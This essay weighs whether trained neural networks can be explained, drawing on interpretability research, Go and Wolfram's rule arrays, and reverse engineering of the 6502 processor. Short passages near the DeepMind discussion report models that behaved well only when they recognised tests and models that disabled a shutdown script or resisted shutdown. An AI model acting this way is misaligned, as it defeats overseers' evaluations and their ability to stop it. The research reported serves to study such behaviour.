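Philosophers of science disagree about whether researchers need to understand a network to learn about the world from it. Some compare a network to a small routine inside a larger program, such as one that computes factorials for a climate model. A climate scientist does not need to know how the routine works, as long as its answers are right. On this view, not knowing how a network gets its results is equally harmless.

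Critics reply that factorials have a short definition, which anyone can use to check the routine. Recognizing handwritten digits has no such definition. The pictures in a standard test collection have 28 × 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible pictures, and the collection has labels for only 70,000. Nobody can confirm that a network computes the right function on the rest.

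The disagreement depends partly on what "understanding" means. In a weak sense, a network helps scientists understand something if it predicts accurately, shows how something could happen, or points to a pattern worth investigating. Explanatory understanding means knowing why something happens, which requires a nearly correct explanation. A network can provide weak understanding without explanatory understanding. For example, one model for deciding which patients to admit to a hospital was accurate for most patients but relied on a misleading correlation and made harmful predictions for some.

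This debate is about science done with networks, but the distinction also applies to the networks themselves. Guest and colleagues point to knowledge of a network's design and purpose, which is understanding in a weak sense, but explaining why a particular trained copy gives one answer rather than another requires explanatory understanding.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that society needs what they call functional understanding, meaning knowledge of how the parts of a trained system work together to produce its behavior. They contrast this with methods that explain one decision at a time, such as highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced its classification, or describing what change to a person's data would have led to a different decision. They consider these methods useful, but say that even many such explanations do not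 reveal how the system will behave in unfamiliar situations.

Proponents of this view cite CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Highlighting the label would show what CLIP responded to, but not why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the error and predicts that other labels will cause similar ones.

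A tester who happened to try a labeled apple would also have discovered the problem, but knowing about the neurons gives testers a reason to try labels. Kästner and Crook think this matters most where errors are dangerous, such as in a system that scans for weapons at an airport, because nobody can test every possible input. They cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which would have required the people overseeing high-risk systems to "fully understand" their capacities and limitations.

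Kästner and Crook acknowledge that this research is slow and expensive, and may not be worthwhile when little is at stake. They also respond to the objection that models with billions of parameters are too complex. They argue that researchers do not need to examine every parameter, because patterns recur within a network and a fairly abstract description is often enough. The CLIP example supports this argument, since the explanation required knowledge of only certain neurons.

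### Evidence against a proposed algorithm

A skeptic might still suspect that observers read "the algorithm" into the numbers. People easily see patterns in noise, and a file of parameters contains no statement that the network measures how far apart its inputs are. Interpretability researchers share some of this worry. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite three papers that found explanations of networks to be misleading, and warn that a plausible explanation can be incomplete or unrelated to what happens inside the network.

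Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but this would not mean that the pond represents the word. Researchers therefore need to intervene on the network to test whether it uses the information. In the account of causation that Millière and Buckner use, X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

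*A Mathematical Philosophy* adopts three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether an activation represents a property. Network B is small enough for us to apply these tests to the claim that its first neuron, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), represents how far the first input exceeds the second.

- **Information:** the activation must vary with the property. It is 1 on (1, 0), 3 on (5, 2), and 0 whenever the first input is not the larger one.
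- **Use:** removing the information must make the network perform worse. With this neuron set to 0, B wrongly gives 0 on (1, 0).
- **Misrepresentation:** inserting the activation from a different input must mislead the network in a predictable way. If a researcher runs B on (0, 0) but replaces this neuron's activation with the 1 from (1, 0), the output is 1, as if the first input were larger.

B's activations can show that an explanation of B is false even when it fits all four outputs for exclusive-or. One such explanation is that B, like A, works by adding its inputs. But B's two neurons both have an activation of 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), where the totals are 0 and 2. The output depends only on these two neurons, so B cannot be using the total.

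The proposer could try to rescue the story by adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a criterion for this, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch: a good explanation should be hard to vary. They give an explanation E the score

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its score. Every exception increases k(E), so it is only worth adding if it improves the fit by more than that. The weak point is k(E), because researchers have not settled on how to measure the simplicity of an explanation.

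The proofs by Gross and colleagues provide another way to check an interpretation. Their method never guarantees a higher accuracy than the network has, even if the interpretation behind the proof is wrong. But the less the interpretation matches the network, the more the proof has to rely on worst-case assumptions, and the lower the accuracy it can guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful interpretations led to better guarantees, so a false interpretation would tend to produce a low one.

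Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt a well-known argument about science, that it would be a miracle for our best theories to predict so well if they were far from the truth. In their version, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted the activations at every layer, and the effects of interventions on them, without describing roughly what the network does. The strength of this argument depends on how demanding the tests are, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak. Even if an explanation passes, a different one might pass the same tests.

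Kästner and Crook describe a case in which researchers tested one explanation in several ways. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies pictures, that seemed to detect curves. The network uses more than 50,000 parameters to do this, but its procedure can be described in a few sentences. The first neurons detect edges at particular angles, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into clearer curves.

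One alternative was that the neurons recognized a limited set of curved objects. The researchers tested this with artificial pictures and found that the neurons responded to curves regardless of their color or whether the shapes were filled in. One of the researchers then followed the description to choose the weights for a new set of curve detectors by hand, and these responded to the same pictures much as the originals had. This would have been very unlikely if the description were made up. The test covered curve detection in the first five layers of one image network, so it doesn't show how much of the rest of the network can be described as briefly.

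## The view that a trained network has no short explanation

A third group of writers accepts that a trained network follows a procedure and that researchers can describe parts of it, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They doubt that anyone can describe the whole procedure briefly enough for a person to understand it.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about how objects look. Students in a deep learning course come to understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

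### Rules for tic-tac-toe and rules for Go

Lillicrap and Kording explain this difference by compressibility, which is how much a description can be shortened and still work. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ games. Even counting only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options per move, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Advice that eliminated half of these would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

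Lillicrap and Kording also describe the rules for playing Go well as "heavy tailed", meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them can still improve a lot by learning the rest. In tic-tac-toe, a player who knows three rules would gain nothing from a fourth. People have long tried to distill Go into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think that networks that play Go well are complicated because the game is complicated.

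The number of possible games is, on its own, weak evidence that Go has no short winning rule. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Large heaps allow an enormous number of games, but a player can win from any winnable position by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in each column. The case that Go is different therefore rests mainly on people having searched for such a rule without finding one.

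### Complexity that comes from the world

Lillicrap and Kording expect a network with broad abilities to be even harder to compress than one that plays Go, because most of what it has learned comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. People can recognize roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and they seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the compressed networks made no sense to a human reader.

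If this view is right, the difficulty comes from how much a network has learned rather than from its use of matrices. Any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would need to store a great deal about everything people write about, whatever its design. Matrices may even be comparatively easy to study, because a researcher can copy a network, stop it at any layer, read any number exactly and run it again with one change. In a brain, by contrast, neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a single connection can take a lot of work.

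Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that if an advanced model could be explained briefly enough for a person to hold the explanation in mind, the model itself could probably be far smaller. The model's parameters take up terabytes, whereas such an explanation might be a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of the size. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

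Hendrycks and Hiscott object that a short summary of a trained network would leave out the unusual cases. They say that models are complex largely because they have to handle situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these are often the situations in which AI is dangerous.

These arguments make it likely that a complete account of a language model would be very long, but a long account can still be easy to use. A phone book has no short description either, and anyone can find a number in it. If a large team of programmers wrote a chatbot by hand, with a chess program, an algebra program and a long list of facts, nobody could remember all of it. But an engineer could find the line about where penguins live, change "Antarctica" to "Canada" and predict which answers would change. Training produces no index of where each fact is stored, so a network is hard to explain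 partly because of how it arranges what it has learned, and not only because of how much it has learned.

### Tasks learned without a visible mechanism

Some tasks require no knowledge of the world, so if a network trained on one is hard to understand, such knowledge cannot be the reason. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram studied such tasks with systems much simpler than neural networks.

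Wolfram's "rule arrays" are grids of black and white cells in which the colors in each row depend on the row above. Each position uses one of two fixed rules. In some arrays, one rule makes a cell black if both of two cells above it are black, and the other does so if exactly one of them is. The choice of rule at each position corresponds to a network's parameters. To train an array, Wolfram switched the rule at one random position, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this many times.

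In one task, a pattern that started from a single black cell had to last exactly 50 rows and then die out. In another, the array had to compute a mathematical function, with the position of a black cell representing a number. Training succeeded at both, and different sequences of random changes led to different arrays. Wolfram could display every cell of every array, but he saw no "identifiable mechanism" in most of them, and they seemed to happen to give the right result.

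The 50-row task also has a simple solution, which a person can construct by using the second rule at one well-chosen position. Training normally produced a more complicated one. Therefore, even when a task has a short solution, training may produce a different one.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, instead of making bricks that fit together. The pattern of the finished wall has no explanation except that those were the available stones. He attributes a trained network's lack of a short explanation to computational irreducibility, a property of processes whose result people can find only by carrying out every step. He thinks machine learning would lose much of its power if people restricted it to procedures they could understand.

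Wolfram's main evidence is how complicated the pictures look, but a mechanism can exist without being visible in them. His training method does not favor simple solutions, and it differs from the calculus-based method used for neural networks. Researchers have recovered understandable algorithms from some small networks, including ones trained on addition. The rule arrays show that training can succeed without producing a recognizable mechanism, but not how often this happens in neural networks.

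Wolfram says that every irreducible process contains "pockets" that do have short descriptions, much as a gas has simple laws even though its molecules move in complicated ways. He is unsure whether the pockets in a trained network would reveal anything about how it processes information.

Cole Wyeth gives a more theoretical argument in *Paradigms for computation* (2025), which compares a trained network to a huge logic circuit. For any problem with inputs of a fixed size, some circuit gives all the right answers, even if it has to store them in an enormous lookup table. Computer scientists can prove very little about what smaller circuits cannot do. Wyeth suspects that some compact circuits work for reasons that depend on mathematics "hundreds of years beyond us", or that have no concise proof at all. Both this view and its opposite are guesses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who work in mechanistic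 interpretability, call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture that their field needs in order to succeed.

### Measuring how short an explanation can be

Gross and colleagues made the length of an explanation measurable by writing proofs about networks that pick the largest of four numbers. At one extreme, an empty proof guarantees only that a network's accuracy is at least 0%. At the other, running the network on every possible list gives its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of them between these extremes, and applied them to all 151 networks.

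The strategy that guaranteed 95.3% accuracy relies on the fact that, for networks of this design, right answers on certain simple lists imply right answers on the others. A simple list contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the list 60, 12, 31, 7, for example, the proof checks the simple lists that have 60 as their largest number, end in 7 and use only numbers from the original. There are at most 64³ combinations of three numbers, or about 262,000. The advantage over checking every list grows with the length of the lists. Adding a fifth number multiplies the computation needed to check every list by about 80, but the computation needed for this proof by only about 1.6.

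The shortest useful proofs also rely on how the network's attention works. The attention scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the network might attend to. The rows are almost identical, so a single list of 64 scores can nearly replace the whole table. The guarantees from proofs that use such simplifications range from 70% to almost nothing, depending on how the proofs treat the small differences the simplification ignores.

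Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each explanation leaves to be measured from the network. Checking every list leaves about 1.1 billion, because the network produces 64 scores for each list. The 95.3% proof leaves about 16,000, and the lowest count for any strategy they tabulate is about 4,000. That is still about half the network's 8,320 parameters, even though the network's method can be described in one sentence.

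Assuming the worst about these small differences can greatly overstate the total error. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but in the worst case it is 100. The attention table is the product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit they could prove on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

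They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, a learned algorithm's main idea may be easy to state even when the reason it works so reliably is not. They suggest that future research could settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of proofs that cover the worst case.

Later researchers used the method to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that learned to combine operations such as rearrangements of four objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to name the one that has the same effect as doing both in order. Earlier studies had interpreted such networks differently. The researchers turned the interpretations into proofs and found that their own interpretation, which was more complete, gave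 shorter proofs and better guarantees.

In these studies, people had to write the proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this and tests parts of it on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a second model trained to rewrite the activations of many layers as a few active features from one long list. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The proof handles each feature separately and counts any interaction between features as an error.

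The proof gives a meaningful guarantee within a single layer of neurons, but for the whole model the errors are so large that it guarantees nothing. One reason is that the features interact a lot. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounts on average for only 30% of what the features contribute at a neuron. Penalizing interactions while training the crosscoder raised this share to 80% but made its reconstruction of the activations about 20% worse. A list of features is therefore far from a complete explanation, but how much it leaves out depends partly on how researchers choose the features.

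### Studying training instead

Lillicrap and Kording advise researchers to study how networks learn. A network's design, the score it is trained to improve and the rule for adjusting its weights fit on a few pages, and engineers who know them can build networks for other tasks. The trained weights are of little use beyond the task the network already performs.

Lillicrap and Kording give neuroscientists the same advice. Human DNA contains at most six billion bits of information, or about 750 megabytes, and much of it is redundant or unrelated to the brain. The rules by which a brain develops and learns may therefore be much easier to describe than everything an adult has learned.

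Wyeth is also more hopeful about a theory of training than about understanding trained networks, but *Paradigms for computation* raises a problem for this approach. Language models learn during use as well as during training. A model given a few examples of an unfamiliar task in its input can often do the task without any change to its parameters. Training produces the procedure the model uses to learn from these examples, so that procedure does not appear in the training code. Wyeth considers it a bad sign for AI safety if people can understand advanced systems only indirectly.

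The same training code can also produce different algorithms. Gross and colleagues note that networks with similar training and similar performance may have significantly different weights. An engineer who wants to know what a particular network will do in an unusual situation therefore has to examine that network.

### Working without a complete explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying networks from the top down, as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. They favor representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They use the method themselves, so they have a stake in its success.

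They also argue that more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing of lasting value. In one of their examples, a pattern in what activated a neuron of the language model BERT disappeared when researchers switched to a different set of sentences. In another, Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task, and those parts did the task less well when the task's format changed slightly. These cases are good evidence that researchers have announced simple explanations too early. Hendrycks and Hiscott also include maps that highlight the important parts of a picture, some of which barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. This example is weaker because such maps are not meant to recover an algorithm.

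Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends the field more broadly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts accepts criticism of particular techniques, but includes informal analysis of why a system behaves as it does in interpretability, and finds it hard to deny that such analysis helps.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team came to share some of these doubts, and in December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made. It also found that most existing techniques struggle with the behavior that now matters most, that of large models acting in complex environments and writing long chains of reasoning. More capable models also let researchers study questions that had previously been out of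 reach.

Nanda's team now starts from a concrete problem, chooses a task that will show whether it is making progress, and tries the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Researchers identified a direction in the model's activations associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognizes tests. The subtracted direction might itself have contained something that caused bad behavior, but the team does not think this happened.

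The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites activations as a few active features, much like a crosscoder but usually for a single layer. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

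The team's impression is that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behavior, and "a long tail" of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have mostly succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the rest. This picture resembles what Lillicrap and Kording say about Go, although the team says its decision does not depend on this picture.

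### Whether a better description could still be found

Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" that gives short descriptions of trained networks. Their test for such a language is whether a programmer could use it to write a strong image recognizer or Go player without training a network. The hand-built curve detectors for InceptionV1 meet this standard for one small part of a network.

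Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behavior in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads (attention steps that run side by side), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team does this by training new models from scratch to be easier to interpret, an approach Gao accepts cannot itself scale up to the most advanced models. The result shows that the length of an explanation depends partly on how a network was trained, but not that a model as capable as today's best could be explained this briefly. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and that full understanding may be impossible.

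*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, makes a different objection to Google DeepMind's approach. It warns that if researchers judge each method by whether it beats simpler ones at a practical task, the methods that survive will be those that performed well, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model.

Many questions about a network may not require a full explanation. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with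 this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

A reader of Gao's essay argued that a partial explanation cannot make anyone certain of the answer to even one question about a network. Hidden structure elsewhere could change the answer, and ruling that out requires knowing about the whole network. Researchers can still test a partial explanation by predicting what a change will do, as Nanda's team did when it changed Gemini's instructions.

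## How computer hardware and software are explained

Computers are a good test of the three views because people understand them at every level, from the switches on a chip to the purpose of a program. Engineers also have complete low-level descriptions of some chips, so it is possible to check how much those descriptions explain and what people add to them when explaining a computer.

### One addition, from transistors to a video game

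Suppose a video game adds five points to the player's score. The game runs on the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari VCS game console.

The chip consists of transistors, which are switches with three terminals. A high voltage on one terminal lets current flow between the other two. At this level, adding five points is a changing pattern of voltages on thousands of wires.

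A few transistors make a logic gate. In one common design, two transistors sit in a row between an output wire and the ground, while the power supply weakly pulls the output toward a high voltage. The output drops to a low voltage only when both transistors are on. Describing the circuit as a logic gate adds a new level, at which a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. An engineer can then ignore the exact voltages, since 4.2 volts and 4.8 volts have the same effect on the gate. Engineers call this circuit a NAND gate ("not and") because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

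Gates combine into circuits that do arithmetic. Four NAND gates can compute exclusive-or, and nine are enough for a one-bit adder, which adds one column of a binary sum. The adder takes two digits and the carry from the column to the right, and produces one digit of the answer and a new carry.

| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
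| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row of the table, 1 + 1 + 1 is 3, which is 11 in binary. If we read the 0s and 1s as digits, the table shows that the circuit adds them. Engineers can build an adder in several ways, but every correct design has the same table, so anyone who uses the adder can ignore its gates.

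Eight one-bit adders in a row, each passing its carry to the next, can add two bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). For 37 + 25, the inputs are 00100101 and 00011001 and the output is 00111110, or 62. The 6502 does this kind of addition when it reaches the byte 105 in a program. The processor's manual defines 105 as an instruction to add the next byte, plus any carry, to the number in the accumulator, a small store inside the chip. The instruction level introduces the idea of a program, a sequence of steps that the processor fetches and carries out one at a time. A programmer with the manual can ignore how the chip adds.

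To give the player five points, the program needs seven bytes: 165, 128, 24, 105, 5, 133, 128. They copy the number at memory address 128 into the accumulator, clear the carry, add 5 and copy the result back to address 128. In a modern programming language, a programmer would write only

score = score + 5

and a program called a compiler would translate the line into bytes. The source code adds a name for what the number stands for. It lets the programmer ignore the memory address and even the choice of processor, because the same line also works on a laptop with different instructions and billions of transistors.

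The highest level of explanation is the code's purpose. The line exists because the player earns points for shooting an alien, and it adds 5 because that alien is worth five points. Someone who only wants to play the game can ignore the code.

Sometimes the line of source code doesn't explain the result, and the explanation is at a lower level. A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so if the game stores the score in one byte, a player with 253 points who earns five more ends up with 2.

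Someone who knew only a chip's transistors and their connections could simulate the chip and predict every picture on the screen. They would still have to discover that some of the voltages represent digits, that a group of transistors is an adder, and that one of the numbers is a game's score.

### Neuroscience methods on a processor

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with the brain, and they cannot easily check their answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the 6502, a microprocessor that engineers fully understand.

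An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Their simulation is accurate enough to run games, and gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on it. They studied the games starting up because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play.

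In one experiment, they copied the lesion studies in which neuroscientists examine what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture:

- 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game
- 1,560 stopped all three games
- 200 stopped two games
- 186 stopped only one game.

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

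A neuroscientist who did not know the chip might conclude that the transistors whose damage stopped only *Donkey Kong* were "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. One game may need a certain circuit to start while another does not, and a different set of games would give different results. The experiment shows that damaging these transistors stops the game, but it does not explain what they do.

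Recording the chip's activity was no more successful. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation. Most pairs of transistors in a sample of 64 seemed almost unrelated, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent failed badly.

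Some methods did find real structure. One algorithm grouped transistors by their connections and separated those that store information from those that mostly reverse a signal, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers (the chip's small stores) influence the accumulator. But it missed the reverse influence in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly found communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

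Jonas and Kording also summarized the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the clock signal that synchronizes the chip, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but finding them does not reveal how the chip adds or follows a program. Someone without the list would also have had trouble recognizing them.

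None of the methods revealed that transistors form gates, gates form adders and adders carry out instructions. Part of the problem was that the chosen games use many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think the lesion experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. More data would not have helped, since they already had all of it, but they say a better theory would have, because someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

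### Criticisms and later tests

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor differs from a brain in many ways. It has far fewer parts, engineers designed it, and its transistors have far fewer inputs than neurons do. Jonas and Kording also tested only simple uses of well-established methods, and only while the games were starting. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from such methods, but do not prove that the methods fail on brains.

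Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience's tools. Their units combine many weighted inputs, as neurons do, and the networks learn their tasks. Researchers can still record and change everything in them. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the right answer may let that knowledge guide them to it and then credit their method.

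When researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against, they have to test it by changing the network and seeing whether the predicted effect occurs. In an example from Lindsay, a network classifies handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. An analysis appears to separate activity about the digit from activity about the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise activity should make the network more accurate. If accuracy does not improve, the analysis has produced only a plausible explanation.

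Studies of networks had already cast doubt on some popular methods. Lindsay cites several studies in which neurons with strong, specific responses mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists have long assumed, and were sometimes associated with worse performance. In another study, a common way of comparing the activity of two networks was sensitive to differences unrelated to how they did the task, but an analysis of how activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

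### Parameters as a compiled program

Mechanistic interpretability researchers often compare a trained network to a compiled program without its source code. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field's work by analogy with turning such a program back into source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as a complete account of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

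In June 2022, Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set out the comparison in detail.

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled program | Parameters |
| Processor that runs the program | Architecture (the network's design) |
| Contents of memory while it runs | Activations |
| Variable, such as the score | Neuron, or a direction across several neurons |
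| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |

A compiled program keeps the instructions but usually loses the variable names. A reverse engineer who finds the seven bytes from the video game can tell from the processor's manual that they add 5 to the number at address 128. To learn what the number represents, the engineer has to see how the rest of the program uses it. If other instructions set it to zero when a game begins and draw it at the top of the screen, it is probably the score. Olah makes the same point about a neural network's parameters. Each parameter describes how one activation affects another, so nobody can say what it contributes without knowing what both activations represent.

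The comparison also suggests how people could understand a system with too many possible inputs to test. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, but a programmer can understand it by reading one line of code that covers them all. A network's parameters are also a finite description that covers every input. There may be hundreds of billions of parameters, but Olah points out that compiled operating systems are also very large and that people often manage to understand them. He does not expect explanations of networks to be short or easy to obtain.

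Reverse engineering a neural network depends on being able to divide its activations into parts that make sense separately. People who reverse engineer software have to divide a program's memory in the same way, but this is usually easier because processors work on whole bytes and programmers rarely pack unrelated things into one byte. Olah expects functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, to make networks more likely to keep one feature per neuron, but he acknowledges that many neurons do not fit this pattern.

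### Where the comparison fails

Engineers designed the levels of a computer to be separate. A logic gate pushes its output voltage close to the level for a 0 or 1, which removes small errors before they reach the next gate. A description in 0s and 1s is therefore exact as long as the chip works properly. Most neural networks have no such correction between layers. For example, the one-sentence description of the networks that pick the largest of four numbers is only approximately true.

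An engineer can replace a chip's adder with a different design without changing any program. Training does not reward a neural network for keeping its levels separate in this way, since any arrangement that reduces the loss will do. The network's parameters are both the machinery and the only record of the algorithm, so Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels can merge. Ku and colleagues note that a language model's algorithms often have no obvious location in the network. Researchers can sometimes find a replaceable part, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but they have to find its boundaries by experiment.

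A reverse engineer also starts with knowledge that an interpretability researcher lacks. The 6502 manual lists what the byte 105 does when executed as an instruction, and it does the same thing in every program. A parameter of 0.7 has no fixed meaning across networks. The reverse engineer usually also knows that people wrote the program in a language designed for people, with standard structures such as loops. A network never had source code, so there may be no such structures to recover.

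A compiled program can use a different algorithm from the one in its source code. Given a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, some compilers produce instructions that calculate n(n + 1)/2 instead. A reverse engineer who found this formula would have a correct explanation of the compiled program, even though no programmer had written it. Likewise, an algorithm in a neural network could be real even if nobody designed it.

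### What source code leaves unexplained

Even if researchers could turn a network into source code, they would still have questions about it. A short program can try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b and c, with n above 2, and stop if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Any programmer can follow each line. But whether the program ever stops depends on Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. (It never stops.)

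No general method can answer such questions for every program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, such as "always outputs 0". If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program always outputs 0. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could write a second program that runs P, ignores the result and then outputs 0. The second program always outputs 0 if P stops, and outputs nothing if P runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

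People can still understand particular programs despite Rice's theorem, which strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A neural network's single forward pass always ends, so in principle someone could answer any question about its outputs by trying every input. In practice there are far too many inputs to try. A chatbot running in a loop is also closer to the programs the theorem covers.

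Even apart from the limits set by Rice's theorem, ordinary software is hard to understand. CPython, the program that runs most Python code, has had public source code for more than 30 years. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to rewrite its functions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, which forced the agents to state exactly what each function does in unusual cases. By November 2026, the rewrite covered 16% of CPython and had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory when someone runs ordinary code.

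Source code may also leave out what the program is meant to do. If the game's designer wanted each alien to be worth 10 points, the line that adds 5 is a mistake, but a reader can't tell this from the line alone. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behavior that breaks the implicit rules for how software should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because the program doesn't crash.

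### Proofs about software

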